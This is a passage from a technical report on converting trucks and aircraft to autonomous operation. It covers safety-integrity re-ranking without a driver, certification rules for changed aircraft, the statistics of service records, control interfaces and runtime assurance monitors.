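| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

At the highest exposure, a failure that nearly every driver can handle gets ASIL B, while one that many cannot handle gets ASIL D.

Suppose a vehicle's electric power steering stops assisting the driver on a bend. Its engineers may have rated the failure's controllability C1 because the driver can still turn the steering wheel with more effort. An autonomous conversion may steer by commanding the same electric motor, and if that motor stops, nothing turns the road wheels. The bend and the possible injuries are the same, but controllability goes from C1 to C3, which raises the requirement from ASIL B to ASIL D.

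Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied this change of role for the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*. They analysed power steering, steer-by-wire and hydraulic brakes in ordinary vehicles, then considered how the results might change if a highly automated driving system used the same equipment to carry out its commands. They found that the ASILs of some hazards can depend on the malfunction, the level of automation, or both.

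Old equipment is hard to bring up to a higher ASIL. For ASIL D, random hardware faults should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours, a tenth of the limit the standard recommends for ASIL B. Many of the other requirements concern how carefully engineers specified, designed and tested the equipment, and a converter cannot change how a brake controller was developed ten years ago. An older truck may have no ASIL ratings at all, because the first edition of ISO 26262, in 2011, covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, and trucks were not added until 2018.

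Removing the driver does not change every C1 controllability rating to C3, because the rating also counts what other people can do. Other drivers may easily avoid a truck that has stopped on a straight, well-lit road, for example. But the converter cannot count backup software as a substitute for the driver when rating controllability. Under ISO 26262, analysts rank a hazard before they give credit for the system's own safety mechanisms, so the backup must itself meet an ASIL.

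### Dividing a requirement between two systems

A converter who cannot raise an old brake system to ASIL D may be able to add a second system. ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers assign a safety requirement to two independent elements, each able to meet it alone, and develop each to a lower ASIL. ASIL D can be split into B and B, or into C and A. On a truck, the existing brake controller might meet one ASIL B requirement, and a new controller with its own valves might meet the other. This relaxes the development process for each controller, but the two together must still meet the ASIL D limit on random hardware failures.

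The benefit depends on the two systems not failing together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each brake system fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both happening in the same hour is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

If only 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems, shared failures occur at a rate of:

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

The small shared portion makes a double failure about 100 times more likely than the independence calculation suggests.

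Two controllers can fail together if they share a battery, since a single electrical fault can cut power to both. Their cables may also pass through the same connector, where water or a crushed bracket can damage both cables. Even with separate power and wiring, two controllers running the same code will make the same mistake when they receive the same input.

Conversions are especially prone to this because the driver was often one of the independent elements. On many trucks with electronic brakes, the driver's foot on the pedal can still apply the brakes by air pressure if the electronics fail. The air circuit remains after the conversion, but nobody presses the pedal. The designers had less reason to fit a second battery or route cables separately when the driver could act as the backup.

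The same issue arises in aviation, where EASA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. A single failure must not lead to a Catastrophic result, so two autopilots on one power supply could fail to comply even if each was extremely reliable.

### Hazards that nobody listed

An analyst can re-rank the autopilot disconnection because the original assessment listed it. Crews also dealt with problems that nobody had listed. Mohan describes the driver as the fallback that engineers usually rely on for failures they did not anticipate. The hazard analysis has no entries for those failures, so a team could re-rank every entry correctly and still overlook the loss of that fallback.

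Tightening all the targets would not solve this either, because a target also applies only to a failure on the list. Industry guidelines cover combinations of failures, but Cook and colleagues found none for the combinations of conditions that an aircraft may meet in operation. Their number grows quickly. If ten conditions, such as wind, ice, light and traffic, can each take four levels, the total is:

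4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

Ten conditions, each with several levels, can be combined in many ways even before anything on the aircraft fails. A simulator might run a million of these cases, but only after somebody has chosen the conditions and their levels. A pilot could respond to an eleventh condition that nobody had thought to include.

The road-vehicle industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction. It was a draft when Mohan wrote in 2018, and ISO published it in 2022. The standard covers cases such as a camera that works as designed but cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. A list of component failures would not include this hazard.

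### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of finding hazards that treats safety as a matter of control, rather than starting from failures. Stoll (2020) explains in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* that traditional methods treat accidents as the result of independent random failures, so they assume that a machine is safe while all its parts work as intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA after finding that this view did not explain some accidents in modern systems, where working parts had interacted dangerously or people had given the wrong commands.

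The analysis has four steps. First, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazardous states could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. Third, they look for unsafe control actions, which include not giving a command when it is needed, giving one when it is dangerous, giving one too early or too late, and stopping one too soon or continuing it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about.

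In a hypothetical example, a converted haul truck has stopped on a steep mine ramp. The analysts want to prevent a collision with the vehicle behind, so they treat rolling backwards as the hazardous state. The autonomous system controls the parking brake and receives a "ready" signal from the original engine controller. When the analysts consider timing errors, they ask what happens if the system releases the brake too early. They find that "ready" means only that the engine is running, and that the drive may not yet produce enough force to hold the truck on the slope. The signal was adequate as a dashboard light because a driver would have felt the truck pull against the brake before releasing it.

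In this accident, the brake, the engine controller and the software all work as specified. A functional hazard assessment might list a brake that fails to hold and one that releases without a command, but here the brake releases on command. The analysts can now require the system to measure the driving force before releasing the brake, and to reapply the brake if the truck rolls back.

Stoll applied STPA to parts of an uncrewed aircraft belonging to the German Aerospace Center. The analysis included the safety pilot's possible misunderstandings and produced recommendations for design, operation and training. It is modest evidence of how STPA would perform on a legacy platform, because the aircraft was not a conversion and the work was a master's thesis. It does show how much work the method takes, since the unsafe control actions for the start phase alone fill 14 pages and tracing one type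 of cause for six of them takes about 20 more.

The earlier calculations are still needed, because STPA produces no probabilities and so cannot show that a failure meets a target of 10⁻⁷. Brewer and colleagues used it alongside two older methods, one of which traces the effects of component failures. Cook and colleagues mention it only as a tool that may be useful in future work. STPA also depends on what the analysts know about the machine and its surroundings. A team that had seen the haul truck only on level ground could draw the same control structure and fail to consider the slope.

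## How much of the old certificate and service record still counts?

Ranking the failures again shows where a converted machine needs stronger evidence, but much of the old evidence, such as the load tests on a wing, is still valid. Engineers therefore have to sort the old evidence by what each piece depended on.

In *Challenges in architecting fully automated driving*, Mohan, Törngren and colleagues (2016) studied ways to add a self-driving system to heavy trucks. The new system could reuse an old component only if the component's use had not changed from its original specification. It had to send its commands through the existing interface and stay within the data and timing limits that the component's designers had set. The researchers also assumed that every old component was mature, safe and reliable, which anyone converting a real vehicle has to prove.

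The table applies the same idea to other machines.

| Old evidence | What usually carries over | What needs new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a wing, hull or frame | Load tests and calculations within the old weights and speeds | Added equipment, higher loads, more frequent use |
| Engine | Endurance and performance tests at the old ratings | Noticing trouble, and deciding when to stop or restart |
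| Aerodynamics | Lift, drag and natural stability of the unchanged shape | Control by software, including stall protection |
| Brakes and steering | Response to a correct command | Operation after a failure that the driver used to cover |
| Emergency procedures | Very little | Detection, decision and action |

Evidence that never depended on the crew can still stop applying if the machine works harder, longer or differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manufacturer tested a truck's steering motor for 10,000 hours, enough for 1,250 days at the eight hours a day the truck used to work. Without a driver who needs rest, the truck may work 20 hours a day and reach 10,000 hours in 500 days. If a workshop inspects the motor every six months, the motor will run two and a half times as many hours between inspections as it did before. The software may also wear the motor faster per hour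 if it makes constant small corrections where a driver would hold the wheel still.

### The changed-product rule

US law has a formal procedure for deciding which requirements a modified aircraft must meet. Under the changed-product rule (14 CFR 21.101, *Designation of applicable regulations*), an applicant must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements in force on the date of the application, not the older ones that the original aircraft met. The rule allows older requirements if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the area in question, or if the newer requirement would add little safety or be impractical.

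The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency wrote the rule because small approved changes had added up to large differences from the original product. The agency's guidance, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), gives the example of an applicant who wants to raise an aircraft's weight by 5% after earlier increases of 4% and 3%. If the earlier increases did not lead to updated requirements, the FAA treats the new one as an increase of about 12%. A company that adds autonomy in small steps should expect the FAA to add them up the same way.

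A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. A conversion usually keeps the shape and materials, so its classification probably depends on the assumptions. In 2024 the FAA set up an advisory committee, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (CPR ARC), to reconsider the rule and its guidance. The committee found that applicants and authorities had trouble applying the definition of these assumptions consistently, and that some people saw it as a "wild card" for calling a change significant. CPR ARC's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) proposes a replacement that lists a change "from manned to autonomous or unmanned operation" and a reduction in the minimum flight crew among the changes that could invalidate the assumptions.

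The committee also proposed a revised list of examples for small aeroplanes. In its entries on automation, the classification depends on what the pilot still does. The entries for autopilots, autoland and crew numbers come from the existing guidance, and the other two are new.

| Change | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot for instrument flight | Not significant | The original assumptions probably still hold |
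| Emergency autoland | Not significant | It works only if the pilot is incapacitated |
| Autoland | Significant | It invalidates the original design assumptions |
| Different crew number that forces a complete flight-deck rearrangement | Significant | It requires extensive changes to avionics and systems |
| Highly complex integrated systems, for example "fully autonomous" | Substantial | The control scheme is completely new |

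The last entry matters a great deal to converters because a substantial change is one so extensive that it needs "a substantially complete investigation of compliance", according to eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000), and the applicant must then certify the aircraft as a new type. The committee's documents are inconsistent on this point, since its definition of the assumptions gives autonomous operation as an example of a significant change. The note beside the "fully autonomous" entry describes an aircraft that steers by varying its thrust, which does not fit a Caravan with its original rudder and ailerons. The committee would also reserve the substantial class for aircraft that can reuse little or none of their existing compliance data. A conversion that keeps its wing, engine and control surfaces can reuse a lot of that data, so "significant" seems the better classification.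 But the committee's recommendations do not bind the FAA, which makes the final classification.

After a significant change, any area of the aircraft that the change does not affect can stay under its old requirements if the applicant justifies this to the FAA. But the affected area may be larger than the modified parts. In one FAA example, a new fuel tank and fuel conditioning unit alter how the aircraft transfers and measures fuel, so the unmodified tanks are also part of the affected area. Any area that needs a new finding of compliance counts as affected, even if the requirement itself has not changed. An unmodified hand-operated fire extinguisher in a converted aircraft would be an example, because the old finding relied on a pilot to use it.

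A change classified as "not significant" may still have to meet requirements beyond the original ones. If an applicant adds an electronic display of flight-critical air data to an old airliner whose original requirements did not cover lightning, the FAA will still require protection against lightning and strong radio fields. The FAA writes special conditions for novel features that the current rules do not address. Conversions are likely to need some special conditions, because even the current rules for small aeroplanes assume a pilot on board.

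Under the rule, aircraft of 6,000 lb or less, and certain other small, slow ones, start from their old requirements, although the FAA can impose later ones if it finds a significant change. The Caravan is too heavy to qualify by weight. An application to change a small aircraft's certificate lasts three years. A converter that takes longer must file again or obtain a later application date, and a significant change may then have to meet requirements that came into force in the meantime. According to an FAA presentation, the guidance is harmonised with that of the European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, so a converter should find much the same approach there.

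### Testing with a pilot still aboard

A converted aircraft has an advantage in flight testing because its cockpit can still carry a test pilot. Cook and colleagues note that test pilots have traditionally judged an aircraft's handling from their own experience. If no pilot is aboard, the maker may have to turn those judgements into measurable criteria and show that the aircraft meets them across the expected operating conditions. This often takes extensive simulation as well as flight tests.

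A pilot aboard also lets a team test unfinished software without losing the aircraft when the software makes a mistake. But once the pilot takes over, the flight no longer shows how the software would have handled the situation. The team has to reconstruct the likely outcome from recorded data or replay the situation in a simulator, and both methods depend on a model of what the aircraft would have done.

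### What an accident record can hide

Owners of old designs can often cite millions of hours of service. The FAA accepts service history as support for keeping an older requirement, provided the data are "both sufficient and pertinent". Its worked example is the fuel valve of an auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power to an airliner's systems. Under a newer requirement, the crew had to be able to see whether the valve was open, closed or moving. The applicant wanted to keep the older requirement and cited more than 100 million operations of the valve in service. In the new design, the electronics would also abort a start if the valve was in the wrong position, block further attempts and display a warning.

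Most of that argument would still hold if the same aircraft flew without a crew. The valve's record counts operations of the valve itself and does not depend on anybody watching it, and the electronics block a dangerous start on their own. Those two facts make this about as good as service evidence gets for a conversion. Only the displayed warning would need a new recipient.

Functional-safety standards, including ISO 26262, allow a proven-in-use argument, in which a long record of safe operation replaces some of the evidence that a new component would need. This argument is much weaker when it rests on accident records, because they omit faults that the crew caught in time to prevent an accident.

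An illustrative calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a certain fault always causes an accident unless the crew catches it, and that crews catch 99 of every 100 occurrences. The fleet has one such accident in 10 million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The rate of the fault itself is:

10⁻⁷ ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10⁻⁵ per hour

The fault occurred about 100 times in those 10 million hours, and crews dealt with it 99 times. If the owner removes the crew and nothing else handles the fault, the same machine will have about 100 accidents instead of one.

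The estimated fault rate depends heavily on the proportion of occurrences the crews caught, which an owner rarely knows. The same accident rate would imply a fault rate of 10⁻⁶ if they caught 90 of every 100, but 10⁻⁴ if they caught 999 of every 1,000.

The remedy is to count faults rather than accidents. The FAA lists repairs, warranty claims, parts usage and reports of service difficulties among the suitable sources for service experience. A workshop's record of every replaced brake valve gives a failure rate that does not depend on how well drivers handled the failures. That rate is a minimum, because the record omits intermittent faults that cleared before anyone looked.

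### How many hours are enough?

A record with no accidents at all raises a further difficulty, because an event that has not happened yet may still happen often enough to matter. Suppose that an event occurs at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that each occurrence is independent of the others. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, a statistician can set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

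e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

With zero events in n hours, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour this way takes 30 million hours without an event. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year would need 300 years. A single event raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need even longer.

The rule also applies to shorter records. Aurora used its warning beacons for less than ten hours without a collision, which by itself could not rule out a collision rate of 0.3 per hour, or one every three to four hours. Road vehicles need fewer hours than aircraft to support a claim about common crashes. Mohan cites US statistics of about one injury crash per 50,000 vehicle hours, so 150,000 hours without an injury crash would support a claim that a vehicle does at least as well, if the hours covered comparable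 roads and weather.

Hours with a crew do not count directly towards n, because "no accidents" then describes the machine and crew together. The two calculations can be combined to show what they are worth. If crews catch a fraction c of dangerous faults, accidents occur at a rate of λ(1 − c), and a clean record over n hours gives:

λ < 3 ÷ [n(1 − c)]

If the crew prevents 99% of dangerous faults from causing an accident (c = 0.99), a crewed hour provides a hundredth as much evidence about those faults as an uncrewed one. Thirty million crewed hours without an accident would then bound the rate of dangerous faults at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same bound that 300,000 accident-free uncrewed hours would give. The owner cannot calculate how much to discount the crewed hours without knowing c.

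The discount depends on the kind of failure. If the crew could do nothing about a failure, such as a wing breaking in flight, c is zero and every crewed hour counts in full. Tests of the new system with a safety pilot aboard can also count, if the team treats each intervention that may have prevented an accident as an event. The old hours provide no record for software that was not running at the time. After a major software update, the team also has to show that the earlier hours still apply to the current version.

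Even with a long, clean service record, a large aircraft may need other kinds of evidence. Cook and colleagues think flight hours alone may be enough for small drones in separate airspace. For larger uncrewed aircraft that share airspace with others, they expect test hours to be one part of the case, alongside formal design assurance and operating limits.

### Recovering what the old engineers knew

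If service records cannot show how an old component behaves when it fails, engineers can consult its designers' documents. Mohan developed two methods for this with Scania.

The first draws on diagnostic specifications. A modern truck's control units run small tests, called monitors, that check for faults. When a monitor finds one, the unit can save a trouble code and sometimes a snapshot of the conditions at the time. The diagnostic specification links each fault to its monitor, its code and its effect on the truck's functions. The designers need this information to manage faults and repairs, but the team adding an autonomous system can also use it to work out how a component can fail, whether the failure could be reported to the new system, and what the truck could still do afterwards. For example, if a code means that the brakes still work but without anti-lock control, the software can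 be designed to slow the truck when it receives that code.

The second method deals with what the specifications leave uncertain. *ATRIUM* (Mohan, Roos and colleagues, 2017) describes a process for designing a vehicle's architecture, the arrangement of its functions and components, before all the facts are known. Architects often don't know every existing component in detail, and systems bought from suppliers often have unforeseen dependencies. Architects also seldom write down the reasons for their choices.

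ATRIUM separates what the team treats as certain from what may still change. Where a fact is unsettled, the architects can make an assumption and continue designing while specialists and safety engineers investigate it. The team marks each assumption as valid or invalid and traces it to the design decisions that rely on it, so if one turns out to be wrong, the architects can limit the rework to the parts affected. The team also examines how combinations of components and failure modes would affect the vehicle's functions.

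The paper's example is a truck that drives itself on a motorway and is designed to give the driver ten seconds' warning before handing back control. If a blown fuse disables the forward camera that detects the lane markings, the truck needs another way to stay in its lane for those ten seconds. Precise satellite positioning would be expensive, as would detailed maps combined with laser sensors. Side-facing radars could follow the sound barriers along the road, which may be cheaper but is less accurate and works only where there are barriers. The truck could also always drive behind another vehicle, which would restrict where and when it could operate. Each choice rests on an assumption that the team may not be able to test until much later.

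Mohan gives an example of how such an assumption can fail. A truck's safety case relies on a side camera and a radar watching the same area, so either can cover for the other. Testing then shows that water spray blinds the camera 40% of the time in some markets. Both devices work as specified, but the truck has only the radar for much of the time. Moving the camera may disrupt the software that classifies objects, and adding a wiper introduces another control unit with its own safety requirements. A team that had recorded the assumption could at least trace which parts of the safety case depended on it.

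The Scania case studies uncovered component failures against which the planned architecture gave too little protection. Scania adopted ATRIUM and commissioned a prototype tool to support the wider methodology. This is reasonable evidence that engineers found the methods useful, though Scania employees helped develop them and judged the results. It does not show that trucks designed this way have fewer accidents. The methodology assumes that the safety requirements are correct and that a functional description of the old platform exists. It does not explicitly address variation between trucks, although manufacturers customise heavy trucks extensively and owners may rebuild them for other work.

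### When the converter did not build the machine

These methods suit a manufacturer converting its own design. An outside company may have no access to the diagnostic specifications, load calculations, source code or original hazard analysis. The FAA applies the same test to a change whether or not the applicant holds the original certificate, so the outside company has to meet the same standard with less information. For instance, it may have to justify a claim that an area is unaffected without knowing everything connected to that area.

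The most direct solution is to buy access to the data from the original maker, but the maker may refuse, especially if it plans a competing system. Mohan and colleagues point out that standard interfaces would let independent companies sell driving systems for many makes of truck, while with proprietary interfaces the truck makers would have to design the systems themselves. The researchers expected liability to depend on who supplied the driving system, who integrated it and who verified the result.

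Without the maker's help, the converter can measure how the machine responds in tests. This works well for properties that show up every time, such as the delay between a brake command and the braking force, but badly for rare failures. A thousand hours of trouble-free testing bounds a failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻³ per hour, far above the 10⁻⁷ that a critical function may need. The converter can also treat the old component as untrustworthy and add an independent monitor and backup. That reduces the need to know how the component works inside, but the converter still has to know enough about the component's power supply and wiring to show that the backup is independent.

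Public accident reports and mandatory airworthiness notices fill some of the gaps, but warranty and parts data usually belong to the manufacturer. The FAA acknowledges that there may not be enough relevant service data for small aeroplanes and helicopters, because these fleets fly relatively little.

The converter also has to know the exact configuration of the machine it is converting. Aircraft with the same model name can differ greatly, and the FAA requires an applicant to start from one specific configuration. After 20 years in service, an aircraft may carry several modifications from different companies. If the converter analysed the aircraft as it left the factory, its evidence may not cover the aircraft as modified. The evidence also may not cover new software that the original maker issues for a control unit after the conversion, if the converter has never tested it.

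### A proven platform or a new design?

The best argument for starting with a proven platform is that long use uncovers flaws that no analysis predicted. Operators learn where metal cracks, which seals leak in the cold and which connectors corrode, and manufacturers then fix many of these problems. A new machine has similar flaws that its designer has not yet found. The FAA similarly says that it "makes little sense to mandate changes to well understood designs" with acceptable service experience merely to satisfy new standards. For structural and engine failures that no crew could have corrected, the old service hours count in full, and a new design would need decades to match them. The converter can also concentrate its effort and money on the new part.

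The best argument for a new design is that the old one was designed to fail in ways a crew could handle. Many electronic systems in trucks switch themselves off when they detect a fault, which is safe if a driver can take over. Mohan and colleagues found that this would limit the availability of a driverless truck, because faults that a driver could have managed would take it out of operation. A new design can include separate power supplies and wiring from the start, so that it keeps working after a fault. It can also avoid what they call accidental complexity, the tangled dependencies that build up as engineers add functions to a platform over many years. Reusing the whole platform means keeping those dependencies and adding diagnostics and error handling to cope with them.

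Neither choice is clearly cheaper overall. A truck without a cab is cheaper to build, but the electronics inside the cab would have to move somewhere harsher, and the change could disrupt the crewed models that share the platform. A separate driverless model avoids that disruption but loses some resale value, because a later owner could not easily rebuild it for a driver. Mohan and colleagues thought reuse would appeal to a company in a hurry, but a redesigned platform might be preferable in the long term.

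The case for reusing existing parts is strongest for the wing, hull, frame and engine, because their service records depend least on the crew. It is weakest for brakes, steering, power supplies and control electronics, because the crew often served as the backup. A converter can therefore keep the first group and replace much of the second, though every replacement adds to what must be newly proved safe. Neither keeping nor replacing these parts provides evidence for the safety of the software that takes over the crew's decisions.

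## How is an autonomous system joined to controls built for hands?

An autonomous system has to work through the machine's old brakes, steering, power supplies and control electronics, the parts whose safety evidence depended most on the crew. Engineers converting a machine can add motors that move the existing levers, yoke or pedals, send electronic commands to a system that already moves those controls, or replace the whole path from the controls to the wheels or rudder. They may combine these methods on one machine, for example by sending electronic commands to the engine and adding a motor to the steering column.

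### Moving the existing controls

The least invasive method leaves the controls in place and adds an actuator, a device that moves them, such as an electric motor. On a truck, this could be a robot in the driver's seat. On a small aeroplane, it is usually a servo, a motor that pulls on the control cables through a clutch. When the computer commands a movement, the servo turns and the control surface moves as if a pilot had moved the yoke.

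An actuator can jam and hold the control in place, run away and move the control without a command, or oscillate. A pilot can often deal with these failures by switching the actuator off or overpowering it.

An FAA directive in the Federal Register (2024) covers aeroplanes retrofitted with one configuration of Garmin's GFC 500 autopilot under a supplemental type certificate. On one of them, the automatic pitch trim ran away when the pilot first engaged the autopilot. Pitch trim relieves the pilot of constantly pushing or pulling on the yoke, so a runaway pushes the nose up or down with growing force. The software mishandled certain hardware failures in the main pitch servo, so a fault in one actuator could make another run away. The FAA estimated that 5,900 US aeroplanes needed the software update, which took about an hour to install. FAASTeam's *Garmin GFC 500 Autopilot Notice* (2022), issued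 that November, passed on Garmin's instruction to pull a circuit breaker and fit a collar to keep it out until an update was ready.

With no pilot aboard, the aircraft would need an independent device to detect uncommanded trim movement and cut power to the trim motor. It would also need a pitch servo strong enough to hold the nose level against the trim that had already built up.

That strength conflicts with the way engineers protect crewed aircraft. A former rule for small aeroplanes, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), required an autopilot that the pilots could quickly disengage or that one pilot could overpower. The current rotorcraft rule, eCFR's *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, requires that one pilot can overpower the autopilot. Engineers can achieve this with a weak motor or a clutch that slips. *Automatic-pilot System (Acceptable Means of Compliance)* (2022),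 a copy of older European guidance, warns against clutches that can be adjusted so widely that a wrong setting could be catastrophic. On an uncrewed aircraft, a servo weak enough for a pilot to overpower may be too weak to recover from a dive. An optionally piloted aircraft needs a servo that is strong enough to fly it without a pilot but that a pilot can still overpower.

The old autopilot's test results also depended on a pilot. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1329.1A* (1968), since replaced, testers corrected a malfunction one second after its effects had alerted the pilot, and the loads and speeds had to stay within limits. The later rule for large aeroplanes, *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329*, assumes that the pilot starts to correct a malfunction within a reasonable time. A pass in the old test is therefore little evidence of what would happen if nobody intervened. For example, if a failed servo rolls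 an aircraft at 15 degrees per second, a pilot who stops the roll after two seconds limits the bank angle to 30 degrees, but with no correction the aircraft is on its side after six seconds.

The old linkages also have to withstand the actuator's force. Cook and colleagues think the strength requirement still applies when nobody is flying by hand. A motor that drives a lever hard against its stop may load the linkage differently than a person's arm would, so whoever does the conversion has to check the old strength calculations against the new forces.

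### Sending commands through an existing system

If the machine already has an autopilot or electronic brake controller, the converter can send commands to it and add fewer moving parts. However, the original designers usually expected a person to take over if that system failed. Mohan and colleagues point out that cruise control and automatic emergency braking on trucks switch themselves off when they fail. Software that drives the truck through them must therefore detect the loss and command the brakes and throttle directly.

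An old autopilot may have only one computer and one servo for each direction of movement, because the pilot was the backup. Its sensors, power supplies and wiring become critical once no pilot can take over. The European guidance counts all of these as part of the autopilot system, so a safety analysis that covers only the new connection would omit most of what can fail.

Old sensors may supply false or late data. The control units in a truck exchange messages over a Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared data bus with limited capacity. To save capacity, truck makers keep much of the detailed data on local subnetworks, where a new driving system connected to the main bus cannot read it. Mohan and colleagues found that connecting the system to each subnetwork would cause severe cabling and packaging problems, while sending all the extra data over the main bus could force the maker to redesign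 the network. An overloaded bus delays messages. At 80 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds means that the truck has moved on by:

80 ÷ 3.6 × 0.2 ≈ 4.4 metres

A frozen sensor can be harder to detect than a dead one, because it keeps reporting a plausible value. A driver would notice a speedometer stuck at 60 while the truck was slowing down. The converter can add a counter to each message to expose stale data, but if the sensor freezes while its control unit keeps sending new messages, the fault can only be detected by comparing the reading with an independent measurement.

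The bus may also accept forged commands. A standard CAN message has an identifier that shows what kind of data it carries, but nothing to prove who sent it. Its checksum detects accidental corruption, but an attacker can calculate a correct checksum for a false brake command. The risk was smaller when an attacker usually needed physical access and a driver could respond to odd behaviour. A conversion often adds radio links for supervision and software updates, and may remove the driver.

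Mohan and colleagues judged that a robot in the driver's seat would be least affected by the old truck's security weaknesses, and that exposure to them would grow as the driving system was more closely integrated with the truck's electronics. The company converting the truck can place a gateway between the driving system and those electronics that passes only listed commands within set limits. New control units can also attach a cryptographic code to each message to prove its origin. An old brake controller cannot check such a code, so the wiring between it and the gateway has to be physically protected. The gateway also becomes critical, because no commands reach the brakes if it fails.

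### Replacing the control path

The converter can instead remove the old cables or valves and install actuators with fully electronic control. The designer can then choose the force, speed and number of channels that the autonomous system needs. But the old mechanical link may have worked without electricity, and its service record doesn't apply to the new equipment.

Adding a second channel with the same software would leave both channels open to the same fault. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering for critical systems, reports that the established defence for digital controls in nuclear plants is to build the channels to different designs. That costs more, and both design teams can still make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty specification.

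All three methods make the machine more dependent on electricity. The pilot of an aeroplane with cable controls can keep flying after a complete electrical failure, so its generator and battery may never have had to meet the standard required of flight controls. Once servos replace the pilot, the same failure leaves the aeroplane uncontrolled. If a steering motor shares a supply with the computer that commands it, the motor may also draw enough current under heavy load to lower the voltage and restart the computer.

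| Method | Old parts that become critical | New failures to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators on levers, yokes or pedals | Linkages, cables, generator and battery | Jams, runaways, too little force or speed |
| Commands through an existing autopilot or data bus | Its computers, sensors, motors, wiring and power supply | Unexpected shutdown, late or false data, forged commands |
| New control path | Power supply and any remaining hydraulic or mechanical parts | Loss of all power, one software fault in every channel |

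### Five designs for a driverless truck

Mohan and colleagues compared five ways to add a driving system to a heavy truck. They divided the truck's existing control functions into three layers. The lowest layer controls individual systems, such as the brakes. The middle layer coordinates these systems to control the truck's motion, as cruise control does. The top layer also uses cameras and radar to observe the surroundings, as adaptive cruise control does to keep the truck at a distance from the vehicle ahead.

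| Design | Connection to the truck | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot driver | Uses the wheel, pedals and displays, with no electrical connection | Leaves the truck unchanged | Receives no fault data electronically and adds moving parts |
| Electrical interface | Sends commands to the top layer | Simpler to command and verify than a robot | Little choice in how commands reach the brakes and engine |
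| Deep integration | Bypasses the top layer and commands the middle one | Finer control of the truck's motion | Still lacks detailed data from the lowest layer |
| Distributed system | Spreads the driving system among old components, which engineers may modify | Can keep working after a fault | Higher early cost and more variants to verify |
| Clean slate | Designs the whole platform for autonomy | Fewest unnecessary dependencies | Two platforms to maintain for years |

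The robot driver seems to keep the most existing safety evidence valid, but it would need extra sensors to replace the driver's senses, and even a flat tyre would be hard for it to detect. Its maker would have to prove that it is as skilled as an expert driver, even though the truck's manufacturer may change the truck's software independently. The electrical interface needs an onboard model of how the truck can fail and what symptoms each failure causes, and it may not be feasible if it relies on functions that switch themselves off.

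The researchers thought deep integration was the most viable short-term option among the three designs that leave the old platform unchanged. They preferred the distributed system if a clean-slate design would cost too much. In one version of the distributed system, each level of control passes up only the information the next level needs, which reduces traffic on the data bus. They concluded that a fully automated truck would eventually need a distributed system or a clean-slate design. Even a clean-slate truck would reuse many of the simplest components to save money.

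Researchers and Scania engineers reached these conclusions in 2016 by reasoning, without building and comparing the five trucks. Their analysis assumes a truck that can drive itself in every situation. A haul truck in a single mine meets far fewer situations and can stop more often, so a simpler connection may be enough.

### Runtime assurance

Whichever connection a converter chooses, the software that gives the commands may be too complex to verify fully. Runtime assurance places a simpler, verified system around that software, which can take control when the software misbehaves. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to work on industrial and aerospace control in 1998 and 2001. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition of the F3269 standard, offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving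 the complex software safe at the design stage.

In this arrangement, the complex function flies the aircraft in normal conditions. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency, and a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the complex function's output, with set limits. If a value crosses its limit, the monitor triggers a switch that passes control to a recovery function, such as one that levels the wings and climbs.

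The input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function's job requires. If that job requires level A, the strictest, all four need level A. The complex function does not, so a converter can use a commercial component whose source code is unavailable, and can update it after approval with fewer changes to the certification.

The protection must also cover every condition in which the complex function may operate. For each condition, the applicant needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Otherwise, the aircraft must not operate in that condition.

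The threshold depends on the old platform's response time. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 10 metres per second, the monitor, switch and servo together take 1.5 seconds to respond, and the pull-up uses another 40 metres of height. The monitor must act no lower than:

10 × 1.5 + 40 = 55 metres

If an old servo takes a second longer, the minimum rises to 65 metres, before any safety margin. A threshold set too high would interrupt normal flight, and if the system took and returned control at the same threshold, it could switch rapidly back and forth.

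Runtime assurance does not help with a jammed actuator, because the complex function and the recovery function command the same actuator. The ASTM standard also excludes the integration of hardware and software, so the company doing the conversion needs other evidence that the new computer works with the old servo and wiring. One of the standard's examples is a machine-learning autopilot retrofitted to a crewed aircraft. It has a recovery function and, as a further backup, a pilot who can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. An uncrewed aircraft with the same design would not have the pilot as a backup.

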